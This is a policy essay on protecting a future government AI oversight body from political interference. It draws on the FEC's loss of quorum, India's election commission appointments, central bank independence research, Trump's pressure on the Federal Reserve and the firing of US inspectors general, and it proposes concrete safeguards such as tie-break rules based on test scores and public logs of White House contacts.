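The same rule can protect someone who probably broke the law. Shortly before the 2016 election, Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen paid the adult-film actress Stormy Daniels $130,000 to keep quiet about an alleged affair with Trump. Cohen pleaded guilty in 2018 to making an illegal campaign contribution. The FEC's own lawyers recommended pursuing Trump as well, but in February 2021 the commissioners split two to two, with one recused and another absent, which ended the case. The two Republicans who voted against pursuing Trump argued that the government had already punished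 Cohen and that the agency had too many other cases. The FEC did have a backlog, since it had lacked a quorum for most of 2020, until the Senate confirmed three members that December (Garrett, 2023, *Federal Election Commission*).

The FEC lost its quorum again in 2025. A Republican member resigned in January, Trump fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub in February, and a second Republican left on 30 April, which took the commission below the four members it needs. The last Republican resigned in October, according to LobbyComply Blog's *A FEC Quorum May Be Restored with New Presidential Nominations* (2026), leaving two Democrats.

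Without a quorum, the FEC can't hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, according to Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service. In April 2026 the FEC (2026) told a federal court that it had no authority to argue the merits of a lawsuit against it. One of the two remaining members complained in NOTUS's *‘Hobbled’ Campaign Finance Regulator Cancels Public Meetings Until 2026* that they could not even vote to schedule or cancel a meeting. Staff still publish campaign finance reports and flag missing data. But Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that by December 2026 more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Some offenders may therefore escape penalties because the commission had too few members to act.

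The fixed minimum of four commissioners did stop either party from taking over what was left of the commission, so the two Democrats could not use their sudden majority against Republican campaigns. The FTC has no such minimum, so its two Republicans had continued to act.

Garrett points out that the Justice Department can still enforce the criminal law when the FEC lacks a quorum, and its prosecutors answer to the president. On 24 April 2025, six days before the FEC lost its quorum, Trump ordered the attorney general to investigate illegal donations through online fundraising platforms. The only platform his order named was ActBlue, which Democrats use. A president who can't win a fourth vote on a bipartisan board may not need one if prosecutors have power over the same subject. An AI law that creates a balanced board would therefore also have to limit other agencies' power to act against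 a lab over the same model.

In February 2026 Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and no Democrats. A group of Democratic senators asked for a bipartisan slate (Office of Senator Padilla, *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*). The law limits how many seats each party may hold but doesn't require the president to nominate anyone from the other party. Presidents have usually let the opposition's Senate leaders suggest names for its seats, but this is only a custom.

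The Senate planned to vote on both nominees on the evening of 7 December 2026, weeks before Democrats were to take control of the chamber. *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that former Republican commissioners had pressed for a vote, warning that Democrats could otherwise block the nominees "indefinitely". If the Senate confirms both, the FEC will have two members from each party. An investigation will still need four votes, so any one member will be able to block it. IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms* (2026) noted that Trump could also end the quorum again by firing one more Democrat.

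### India's selection panel

India has tried to make its Election Commission independent by changing who chooses its members. The constitution left the method of appointment to Parliament, but Parliament passed no law on it for seven decades, so the government of the day chose the members. In March 2023, five Supreme Court judges ruled in *Anoop Baranwal* that a panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice would choose them until Parliament passed a law. If the two politicians disagreed, the chief justice would have the deciding vote.

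The panel never chose anyone, because no seat opened before Parliament replaced it. A law passed that December kept the prime minister and the leader of the opposition, but replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister chosen by the prime minister. The government therefore has two of the three votes. It also controls the search committee, made up of the law minister and two senior civil servants, which draws up a list of five names, though the panel may consider others. Under the law, a vacancy on the panel does not by itself make an appointment invalid, so the government could go ahead even if the opposition's seat were empty.

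The leader of the opposition can still object. Rahul Gandhi did so in writing in February 2025, when the panel chose Gyanesh Kumar as chief election commissioner, but Kumar took office anyway. An opposition member without a veto can tell the public about a bad appointment but can't prevent it.

The government has argued that a commission's independence doesn't depend on having a judge on the selection panel, and that the Supreme Court meant its own panel to last only until Parliament acted. Both points have some force. Another reason to keep chief justices off the panel is that the Supreme Court may later have to rule on decisions by commissioners they helped choose. But that supports replacing the chief justice with another neutral member, not with a minister who owes the job to the prime minister.

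Campaigners and an opposition politician challenged the law. The two judges who heard them disagreed in September 2026 over whether to send the case to a larger bench. Justice Dipankar Datta (2026), in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India*, thought the two of them should decide it. IANS's *CEC, ECs appointment law* (2026) reported that he held *Anoop Baranwal* had already settled that the executive must not have exclusive control over appointments. The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026) reported that he also doubted a minister chosen by the prime minister would ever oppose the prime minister on the panel, and said the commission must "be seen to act independently". Justice Satish Chandra Sharma considered the constitutional question still open and wanted five judges to decide it.

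Five judges will hear the case on 19 January 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Five-judge SC bench to hear challenge to 2023 law* (2026). By then the law will have been in force for three years, and the panel under challenge will have selected every commissioner appointed in that time. If an AI law has a mixed panel choose the overseer's leaders, it should require the agreement of someone the government did not pick. Putting that rule where an ordinary majority can't change it would be safer still, though few countries would amend their constitution for an AI agency.

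### Officials who resisted pressure in Michigan and The Gambia

Michigan's Board of State Canvassers has two Republicans and two Democrats. The governor appoints each member from a list their party supplies, and the board can act only if at least one member from each party agrees. In November 2020 it had to certify the presidential result, which showed Joe Biden about 154,000 votes ahead of Donald Trump. The national and state Republican parties asked for a two-week delay to audit votes in the county that includes Detroit.

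One Republican member abstained. The other, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted with the two Democrats, and the board certified the result by three votes to none. If he had also abstained, the Democrats' votes would not have been enough. Van Langevelde explained that the law required the board to certify the totals the counties had sent in and gave it no power to investigate them. A court would probably have ordered certification in the end, but the delay could have given Trump's allies more time to press state legislators to ignore the vote.

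This result depended on a narrow legal duty and a member willing to follow it. The party-balance rule did not secure it, because that rule gave the Republican members a veto. Van Langevelde lost his seat when his term ended in January 2021 and the state party left him off its new list of nominees. A party that chooses its own members can be sure that they are not secretly the president's allies, but it can also punish them for independence.

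In 2022 Michigan's Board of State Canvassers deadlocked 2-2 on whether to put two proposed constitutional amendments on the ballot. The Republican members objected to one of them, on abortion rights, because the printed petition was missing spaces between words. Eight days later the state's supreme court ordered both onto the ballot. It could act that quickly because the sponsors had collected enough signatures and only a narrow legal question remained. Later that year voters amended the state constitution to make certifying election results a clerical duty with no room for discretion.

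In The Gambia, an election commission announced the defeat of the president who had appointed its members. Yahya Jammeh had ruled since a coup in 1994. After the vote of 1 December 2016, the commission's chairman, Alieu Momar Njai, declared the opposition candidate Adama Barrow the winner. Jammeh conceded, then changed his mind a week later and demanded a new election. The commission had meanwhile found an error in its totals and cut Barrow's lead to about 19,000 votes, which gave Jammeh an excuse. Njai insisted that the error did not change the winner. Soldiers occupied the commission's headquarters, and Njai fled the country in January.

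Njai's courage mattered, but he also had good evidence. Officials had counted the votes at each polling station in front of the candidates' representatives, so other people could add up the local results. Jammeh could not quietly replace the numbers, even by seizing the headquarters. He took his complaint to the Supreme Court, which could not hear it because it did not have enough judges. He left only after West African governments sent troops. An AI overseer's test results would be similarly hard to suppress if the lab and the opposition's board members received them at the same moment as the president's appointees.

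### Do independent commissions run fairer elections?

The Gambian election commission was formally independent throughout Jammeh's time as an elected president. Birch and Van Ham (2017) used it in *Getting away with foul play?* as an example of a commission that the government controlled in practice up to 2012. They asked whether formal or actual independence does more for elections, and what else can help when a commission has neither.

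They studied 1,047 national elections held in 156 electoral regimes between 1990 and 2012. Country experts had rated each election from 0 to 4 for problems such as vote buying, intimidation, violence and ballot-stuffing, with higher scores for cleaner elections. The experts also rated how far the commission could act without direction from the government. To measure formal independence, the researchers used a 2006 survey of whether a separate body or a government ministry ran each country's elections. They then compared the ratings, controlling for national income, the voting system, the presence of observers and the commission's resources.

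Formal independence had no significant effect on the quality of elections. About two-thirds of the countries had formally independent commissions, and on average their elections were slightly worse than those run by ministries. Actual independence, however, had a large effect. Moving from the lowest rating to the highest was associated with an improvement of 1.3 points on the four-point scale.

Legal protection may still help. Many countries created independent commissions because their elections were already bad, so comparing countries could hide any benefit. The researchers also had only one yes-or-no measure of formal independence, taken in a single year, so they could not see what happened when a country changed its law. Experts who thought well of an election may also have rated its commission as more independent than it was, which would exaggerate the effect of actual independence.

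Other studies disagree about how much the legal design matters. In *Building Better Electoral Management?*, Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett noted that researchers had found benefits from independent commissions in Latin America and Africa, while worldwide comparisons found a weak or even negative link. They suspected that the worldwide studies had too little detail about how each commission was set up. In favour of formal independence, International IDEA's *Electoral Management during Transition* notes that a commission's autonomy, once established, tends to survive later setbacks to democracy.

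Research has also not settled whether party appointees do worse than neutral ones. Birch and Van Ham described the evidence on party involvement as still inconclusive. The election research therefore gives no grounds for preferring party seats, judges or experts for an AI board.

Birch and Van Ham found that independent courts, free media and free civil society groups were all associated with cleaner elections, and that they made the most difference where the commission was weakest. In 2005, for example, one day before four by-elections, The Gambia's High Court stopped the commission from letting people vote if their names were missing from the main register. Courts had a clear effect only when they were fully independent, while even partly free media helped. But journalists and local observers can't watch a classified test the way they can watch an election. An AI overseer that works in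 secret therefore loses much of this outside help, so its internal independence matters more.

### When an AI board splits 3-3

Suppose Congress creates a six-member AI board with three members from each party and requires four votes for any decision. If a lab submits a model and the members split 3-3, the law has to specify whether the lab may release it.

The default determines which abuse is possible, as it does when a deadline is missed. The president's three members can keep the default by voting together, but they need a fourth vote to change it.

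| Aim of the president's three members | A tie releases the model | A tie holds the model |
|---|---|---|
| Block an opponent's safe model | They fail | They succeed |
| Release a friend's dangerous model | They succeed | They fail |

The opposition's three members have the same powers, so either party can use automatic release to protect its allies or an automatic hold to punish its opponents.

A hold looks safer for the public, but it encourages members to trade approvals. The president's members might delay a harmless model from one lab until their opponents agree to release a doubtful model from another. The first lab would lose months, and the public would still get the doubtful model. Under automatic release, a model could give out instructions for making a pathogen, and nobody can recall those once someone has copied them.

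Here too, the best default depends on the test result. If the board has set a danger threshold of 60 on a 100-point test, a model that scores 45 goes on sale unless four members vote to hold it, while one that scores 75 stays on hold unless four members vote to release it. In both cases the default applies after a 3-3 split, and the president's members need an opponent's vote to change it. A lab whose model is on hold can also get it released without political support by improving its safeguards and scoring below 60 on a retest.

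This only works if the board can't vote on whether to accept the score. Otherwise the members would split 3-3 on that vote. Recording the score should be a clerical duty, as certifying election results has been in Michigan since 2022. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then have to pressure the testers, who would also need protection.

The board would still choose the tests and set the threshold, with four votes, before it knew which lab a change would affect. If it could not agree on a new threshold, the old one would stay. Because models improve quickly, within a year or two nearly every new model could score above 60 and be put on hold, and either party could again block whichever lab it disliked. Congress could avoid this by letting an outside scientific panel propose new thresholds, which would take effect unless four board members rejected them.

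Even then, some ties would keep a model on hold for too long. If the president chooses the chair, giving the chair a tie-breaking vote would hand control to the president. A lottery is a reasonable way to choose between two qualified candidates, as in Mexico, but not to decide whether to release a model that may help someone build a weapon. It would be better to let a tied hold last 30 days, then have a second team repeat the test without knowing the first result. If the new score is below the threshold, the model goes on sale. If it is above, the lab can ask a judge to check that the testers followed the published method. The same procedure should be available when firings leave the board without a quorum.

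A board split between two parties offers little protection to anyone both parties dislike. A lab that had campaigned against a bill with bipartisan support could lose 6-0, even with a score of 45. To guard against that, the law should require members to give written reasons for overriding a test result, and let the lab challenge those reasons in court.

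## Mandate, money and public support: the record of central banks

A ruling party can usually rewrite the rules for choosing an overseer, as India's did, so those rules last longest when the party gains something from them. Central banks are the best-known example. Most democracies leave interest rates to officials whom ministers can't direct, even though a well-timed cut could help the government win an election.

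### Why politicians give up control of interest rates

Economists usually explain this by time inconsistency, which means that a government may have good reason to make a promise today and good reason to break it next year. In *Central bank independence* (2026), Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, traced the idea to a 1977 article by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Applied to inflation, the argument runs as follows:

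1. The government promises low inflation.
2. Workers and employers believe the promise and agree next year's wages on that basis.
3. The government now has a reason to break it. If it cuts interest rates, prices rise faster than wages, employers hire more people, and the economy grows for a while.
4. Workers and employers know this, so next time they build higher inflation into wages from the start.
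5. Prices rise as everyone expected, and the economy gets no boost.

Robert Barro and David Gordon turned this into a mathematical model in 1983. In a simple version, the government tries to keep the following loss as small as possible:

π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, *k* is the extra output the government wants, and λ is the weight it gives to output. Each point of unexpected inflation adds one point of output. Suppose *k* is 4 percent and λ is 0.5. If people expect no inflation, the government does best by creating 1.33 percent inflation. But people can work that out, so their expectations rise and settle at λ*k*, or 2 percent, where the government no longer gains from a surprise. Its loss is then 12. If everyone had believed a promise of zero inflation and the government had kept it, the loss would have been 8.

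In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If that person's λ is 0.1 and the government doesn't interfere, inflation settles at 0.4 percent and the government's loss, by its own standards, falls to 8.16.

A similar problem arises between a government and frontier labs. The government promises to use test access and incident reports only for safety, but once a lab hands over a frank account of what went wrong, officials may find it useful against a critic. Labs that expect this will report as little as they can, and under the voluntary American scheme they can withhold a lot. A president who wants early warning of a dangerous model therefore has some reason to want an overseer that the White House can't direct.

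But the incentive is weaker for AI oversight than for interest rates. A government can't order millions of workers to expect low inflation, but it can threaten a handful of labs with lost contracts until they cooperate. Inflation also hurts the president's own voters, while misuse of an AI overseer mainly hurts opponents, which the president may see as a benefit.

Rogoff's remedy doesn't carry over to AI oversight either. Politicians nearly always want lower interest rates, so a central banker who prefers higher ones corrects the bias. A president might want an AI overseer to be lenient with friends and strict with opponents, and appointing an unusually cautious director wouldn't correct that.

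Politicians who expect to lose power have more reason to limit what the overseer can do, because their rivals will inherit the overseer. American politicians may be in that position now. Democrats are about to take over the Senate and Trump can't run again, so each party can imagine the other in charge of the NSA's tests.

### Mandate, publication, money and markets

A narrow mandate gives central bankers grounds to refuse requests and gives outsiders a standard for judging the bankers. The European Central Bank's main duty is price stability, which it defines as 2 percent inflation. The Federal Reserve must also pursue high employment, so its officials can defend a wider range of decisions. Nagel recalled that Otmar Issing, the European Central Bank's first chief economist, has warned for years that extra duties could erode central banks' independence.

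Central banks also publish much of what they decide. The Federal Reserve announces its interest rate on the day of the vote, names the members who disagreed, and releases full transcripts after about five years. According to Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy*, top officials at 77.8 percent of the central banks responding to a 2025 survey regularly explained their decisions to an outside body. Around 15 percent had faced pressure over their policy or had other concerns about their independence.

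Politicians can also control an agency through its budget. Most American agencies ask Congress for money every year, but the Federal Reserve pays its costs from fees and the interest on its bonds, and normally sends what is left to the Treasury. So a president who dislikes the Fed's decisions can't ask Congress to halve its budget for the next year.

Guaranteed funding does not protect an agency if its own head refuses the money. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, a guaranteed share of the Federal Reserve's income, so Congress could not cut off its funding through the annual budget. In 2020 the Supreme Court let presidents fire the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget chief, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

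Market losses can discourage political interference with central banks. Nagel described a study by two of his bank's economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, who measured how prices moved around Trump's posts about the Federal Reserve, and around some press reports, since his return to office. When pressure rose, share prices fell, gold rose and the dollar weakened. Investors seemed more worried about American institutions than about inflation, since their inflation expectations did not rise. But the pressure also brought Trump part of what he wanted from lower rates, because yields on government bonds fell, which makes government borrowing cheaper.

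### Measuring independence on paper

In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published an index of central banks' legal independence that economists still use. They read the central bank laws of 72 countries and scored 16 features from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.5, and a term under four years 0. The features cover the governor's appointment and dismissal, who makes policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on lending to the government. In the weighted version, the lending limits count for half the total, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills by printing money.

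Davide Romelli's later index uses 42 criteria and spans about 155 countries. It adds central banks' financial independence and their duties to report and disclose, so it covers more of the protections that could matter for an AI overseer.

Early results strongly favoured independence. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries in 1993 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation without slower growth. Cukierman and his colleagues found the same link in advanced economies but not in developing ones.

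The economist Adam Posen objected that countries where voters and banks hate inflation may choose both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, changing the law elsewhere might achieve little. Later researchers tried to allow for this, and most still found that independence lowers inflation, though often by less. The results also vary by country. Nagel cited one study of more than 100 countries that found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Of two other studies that separated rich and developing countries, one found the effect only in rich countries and the other only in developing ones.

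### Measuring independence in practice

Cukierman and his colleagues suspected that some governments ignored their own laws, so they also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. Frequent changes suggest that governors who displease the government lose their jobs. With this measure, the link between independence and low inflation reappeared in developing countries. Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, though, because a government may fire a governor for letting inflation rise, and an obedient governor may stay for decades.

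*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) examines 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. Where a governor left early, or the news mentioned friction with the government or political favour towards the successor, all three researchers read the coverage and judged whether the motive was political. People expected long-term inflation to be about one percentage point above the official target in countries where most changes were political, and more than two points above it where nearly all were. Romelli's legal scores showed no such pattern.

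Politicians can also press a governor without firing anyone. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 for evidence of political pressure, and recorded whether each bank reportedly resisted or gave in. About 10 percent faced pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy. Banks with strong legal independence also faced it frequently. Pressure was associated with higher inflation. In a chapter of *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), Binder reported that 39 percent had faced pressure at least once since 2010. Such reports miss pressure that politicians keep private, so the true share may be higher.

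In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials in US presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016, lasting 53 minutes on average. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. A president may call the Fed chair for advice in a recession, so Drechsel could not treat every contact as pressure. The study instead relied on late 1971, when Nixon was pressing the chair, Arthur Burns, to cut rates before the 1972 election. Nixon and Burns spoke 17 times in each of the last two quarters of that year.

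Drechsel put the contacts into a statistical model with quarterly data on prices, output and interest rates, and assumed that political pressure was the main reason for the surge in contacts in late 1971. The results suggest that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, leaves prices about 7 percent higher after a decade than they would otherwise have been. Output and unemployment barely change.

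Drechsel's method assumes that political pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices, so the results are better evidence of the effect's size and persistence than of its direction. To check whether other events in 1971, such as the end of the dollar's link to gold, explained the results, Drechsel left out the contacts and estimated a general inflationary shock for that year. That shock raised prices only briefly. The results were similar when Drechsel added President Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the bank in the 1960s to Nixon's.

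Bolhuis and colleagues also found higher inflation after political changes of governor, but they found faster economic growth as well. The two studies cover different countries and different kinds of interference, so both could be right. If replacing a governor does bring a year or two of faster growth, a leader facing an election may decide that the later inflation is worth it.

As with election commissions, actual independence predicts results better than formal independence does.

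### Turkey's dismissed governors

Since 2018 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has been able to appoint and dismiss central bank governors by decree. He believes that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it. In July 2019 he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main rate at 24 percent, and complained that Çetinkaya had not followed instructions to cut it. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut rates sharply and lasted 16 months, until the lira slumped. Erdoğan dismissed Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised rates to 19 percent.

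When trading opened after the weekend, the lira lost as much as 15 percent against the dollar. Erdoğan did not change course, and the new governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting rates that September. By October 2022 official inflation had passed 85 percent. The bank's legal duty to pursue price stability and its 5 percent inflation target stayed the same throughout.

Erdoğan won re-election in May 2023 and only then appointed a governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raised interest rates steeply. Erkan resigned in February 2024 after newspaper allegations about her family, and Bolhuis and colleagues treat her case as a scandal rather than a political dismissal. Even so, Turkey had changed governors five times in under five years, and researchers often treat one change every four years as a warning sign.

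The published mandate and the falling lira made the interference obvious, but nobody with the power to stop Erdoğan acted on it. Market reactions protect an institution only if the leader minds the losses, or if courts, legislators or voters respond in time.

### The campaign against the Federal Reserve

Trump wanted much lower interest rates than the Federal Reserve would set. In July 2025 he visited its headquarters, where a $2.4 billion renovation had gone far over its original budget, and overstated the cost in front of television cameras. Jerome Powell, the bank's chair, corrected him. That month Powell also asked the bank's inspector general to examine the project, according to *Fed watchdog finds no crimes in $2.4B building renovation, only mismanagement* (Rugaber, 2026). Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook in August.

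In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating whether he had lied to a Senate committee about the renovation. The office of Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for Washington, ran the investigation, and a grand jury had subpoenaed the Federal Reserve. Powell replied that the real issue was whether the Fed would set interest rates based on evidence or under intimidation, according to Deseret News' *Department of Justice closes criminal investigation into Jerome Powell* (2026).

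In March a federal judge, James Boasberg, cancelled the subpoenas. He found "abundant evidence" that their main purpose was to make Powell obey the president or resign, and no evidence that Powell had committed a crime, according to CBS News' *Judge quashes subpoenas sent to Federal Reserve*. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Rejects Subpoenas of Fed in Powell Case; DOJ to Appeal* (2026) reported that Pirro called the ruling wrong and promised to appeal.

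The Senate gave the president a more pressing reason to stop. Powell's term as chair was about to end, and Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh to replace him. UPI (2026) reported that Republican senator Thom Tillis said he would vote against any nominee until the case was over. Michigan Public's *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026) reports that Pirro dropped the investigation on 24 April and left the renovation to the inspector general, which cleared the way for Warsh.

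The inspector general's report, published on 30 September, found no grounds for a criminal referral but extensive mismanagement. The bank had started the project without a full cost estimate and never fixed a maximum price. Two days later the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the department would not reopen the case, as Brown (2026) reported in *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*. The funding that protected the bank from Congress also let it spend without a yearly budget review, and its mistakes gave Trump's prosecutors something to investigate.

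Unusually for a former chair, Powell kept his separate seat as a governor, which runs until January 2028. He said the administration's legal actions had left him "no choice but to stay". By staying he denied Trump another appointment, and Trump has continued to call for his resignation.

Trump had said he would not have chosen Warsh unless he was confident that rates would fall. On 16 September the Federal Reserve instead raised them for the first time in three years, and Warsh hinted at further increases, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) explained that stubborn inflation and investors' doubts about his independence had pushed him towards a hard line. In this case, markets influenced the new chair more than the president did. Warsh needed investors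 to believe that he would fight inflation, and raising rates was a way to convince them.

Six days before the November elections, the bank left rates unchanged. Warsh said politics had played no part. The decision suited the White House, but ten of the twelve voters supported it, and five of the voters are regional bank presidents whom Trump did not appoint. Cook and one other voter wanted another increase. Anyone who suspects political influence can compare those votes with the inflation figures and with how the same people vote in December.

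Trump has so far failed to get the interest rates he wants or to remove Cook or Powell. Stopping him took a judge, a senator from his own party, two governors willing to endure investigations, and his own pick for chair, who disappointed him. Cook's case is still open, and the next chair may be more willing to comply.

### What could work for an AI overseer

An AI overseer would have few of these supports. A separate agency publishes inflation figures every month, but a year without an AI disaster might mean that the overseer did well, that the models were harmless, or that nobody has noticed the damage yet. No market price would fall within minutes if an official delayed a lab's model for political reasons. The Federal Reserve also had an advantage in court. In *Trump v. Cook*, Justice Kavanaugh warned that doubt about its status could cause "turmoil in the U.S. and world economies", as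 the law firm Paul Weiss noted. A lawyer for an AI testing centre could hardly argue that doubt about the centre's status would have the same effect.

A narrow mandate is the easiest protection to copy. The overseer's only task could be to measure whether a model gives serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its staff could then refuse a request to examine a chatbot's answers about the president. Congress would need to review the mandate every few years, since models may become dangerous in ways it doesn't cover.

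Public test protocols could partly fill the role that the inflation figure plays for central banks. Before each round of tests, the overseer would publish its method and a digital fingerprint of the secret questions. It would release the questions once newer ones had replaced them, so that outsiders could check them against the fingerprint and mark the answers themselves. Some questions about pathogens may never be safe to publish, so the overseer would need outside reviewers with security clearance for those.

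The overseer could also publish how many days each model spent under review. Suppose it reviews 20 models in a year, five of them from a lab that the president dislikes, and those five take the longest. If the order were random, this would have a 1 in 15,504 chance of happening. The lab's models might be harder to test, so the overseer should publish the models' risk scores beside the delays. With only one or two models from each lab, the figures would prove little, but a journalist or a judge could still use them to decide where to look.

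Drechsel's study is a reason to log every contact with the White House as well. The overseer could record the date, the people and the subject, and publish the log every three months. The log would then include the informal reports that a White House office requested from CAISI. Officials could evade it by meeting in private or sending a friend, but an employee who had to record each call would have an excuse to end an improper one quickly.

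Multi-year funding would make it harder to punish the overseer for an unwelcome result. CAISI gets $10 million a year. Congress could approve five years of funding, perhaps $400 million, and have the Treasury pay it on fixed dates. At $80 million a year, that would roughly match the British institute's budget. Vought's refusal of the consumer bureau's money suggests that the law should also require a minimum number of tests each year, so that a director couldn't idle the agency without openly breaking the law. An outside auditor should check the spending to help prevent a scandal that opponents could use against the overseer, like the one over the Federal Reserve's renovation.

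Public support is the hardest protection to build. Nagel argued that legal and actual independence are not enough without a broad consensus that stable prices matter. Central banks have had decades to win that support, and when prosecutors targeted Powell, former heads of the Federal Reserve condemned them. Helge Berger of the International Monetary Fund said in Reuters' *Inflation fight again putting central bank independence under strain* that independence is easy while inflation is low and much harder when central bankers have to do unpopular things. An AI overseer may face the same difficulty the first time it holds back a model that millions of people want.

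The overseer would have more defenders if other organisations relied on its work. Hospitals, banks and power companies already have to decide which models to let into their systems. If they used the overseer's public ratings to decide, they would have a practical reason to object when a rating looked political, and a president would find them harder to dismiss as partisans than a lab or an opposition senator. They can only use the ratings this way if they come out regularly, and CAISI has said nothing about how safely some AI systems performed, which leaves them very little to rely on.

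## Inspectors general, career staff and whistleblowers

A hospital can object to a politically slanted rating only if it knows about the slant. The overseer's own staff and its inspector general are best placed to notice. An inspector general is an official inside the agency who audits and investigates it and also reports to the legislature. Staff and inspectors general can see classified work that journalists can't. But they work for the same government as the people they would be reporting, and since January 2025 that government has fired many of them.

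### What an inspector general can do

Congress created the first inspectors general in the Inspector General Act of 1978, after Watergate. The act requires presidents to choose people for their integrity and ability, regardless of party. There are now 72 inspector general posts, and the president fills 38 of them, according to CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which a group of watchdog organisations signed.

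An inspector general's investigation often starts with a complaint. Staff can demand any record the agency holds, including emails and drafts, and can subpoena documents from outside companies. They interview employees, though most offices can't force a former official to talk. The report goes to the agency head and Congress, and the public can usually read it unless it is classified. If the problem is urgent, the inspector general can send the agency head a special report, which the head must pass to Congress within seven days.

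An inspector general can't order an agency to reverse a decision. If one found that the NSA had held back a lab's model for political reasons, the model would stay on hold until the NSA's director, a court or Congress acted on the report.

Agencies have also fought inspectors general over access to records. In 2015 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that other secrecy laws let the FBI withhold some wiretap and grand jury material from the department's inspector general. Congress responded in 2016 by giving inspectors general access to all records except those a statute specifically bars them from seeing, but disputes have continued. In March 2026 the inspector general for Homeland Security told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. It had denied or revoked access to at least eight databases, and one refusal was holding up a criminal investigation,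 according to *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. CISA, which helps run the American scheme for testing frontier models, is part of that department.

The defense secretary can lawfully do something similar by stopping the department's inspector general's work on intelligence and other sensitive matters to protect national security, but the inspector general must then tell Congress.

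### The review of the FBI's surveillance applications

The FBI needs approval from a secret court to wiretap someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent. The judges normally hear only the government's side, so they depend on the FBI to include facts that weaken its case. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the FBI applied four times to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign.

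The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, examined those applications. His staff read more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. In December 2019 he reported 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI:

- did not tell the court that Page had previously given the CIA information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers;
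- overstated how reliable Christopher Steele, a former British spy whose reports it relied on, had been in the past; and
- left out that Steele's main source had contradicted parts of those reports.

An FBI lawyer had also altered an email to say that Page was not a CIA source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty, and the Justice Department conceded that at least two of the four applications had been invalid.

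Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but he also did not accept the explanations he heard for the errors. To check whether the FBI had treated Page unusually badly, he then sampled 29 applications about other people. The FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported facts, about 20 per application on average. The Justice Department judged only a handful of the confirmed errors serious enough to matter in court, but the sample suggested that much of the carelessness was routine.

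An AI overseer needs the same kind of check, because its tests are also secret and an outsider can't tell a political decision from a careless one. Horowitz could compare Page's case with others because he had the files on people whose cases weren't in dispute. But his report came out more than two years after the surveillance of Page had ended, too late to help him.

### Three versions of the removal rule

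The 1978 Act let the president remove an inspector general for any reason, as long as he told Congress what it was. Ronald Reagan removed all 15 when he took office in 1981, then renominated five after members of both parties complained. For the next 44 years, inspectors general kept their jobs when a new president took over, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025).

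Congress tightened the rule on removing inspectors general in 2008 by requiring the president to give it 30 days' notice. That gave legislators time to ask questions and inspectors general time to hand over their investigations. But a president could still give lost confidence as his only reason, as Trump did in 2020. So in 2022 Congress required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". It also limited the president's power to put an inspector general on leave during the notice period and required acting replacements to come from an inspector general's office.

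Joe Biden was the first president to use the 2022 rule, when he removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general in 2024 after a misconduct investigation. Republican senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime defender of inspectors general, still considered Biden's reasons insufficient.

None of these laws limited the reasons a president could give for removing an inspector general. A president could have complied by writing to Congress that the inspector general was disloyal, giving examples and waiting 30 days.

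### The dismissals of January 2025

On the night of 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities" for the firing, effective immediately. Trump gave Congress no notice or reasons. Pasternak reports that Trump called the firings standard practice and said of the inspectors general, "They're not my people." The White House called those fired "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

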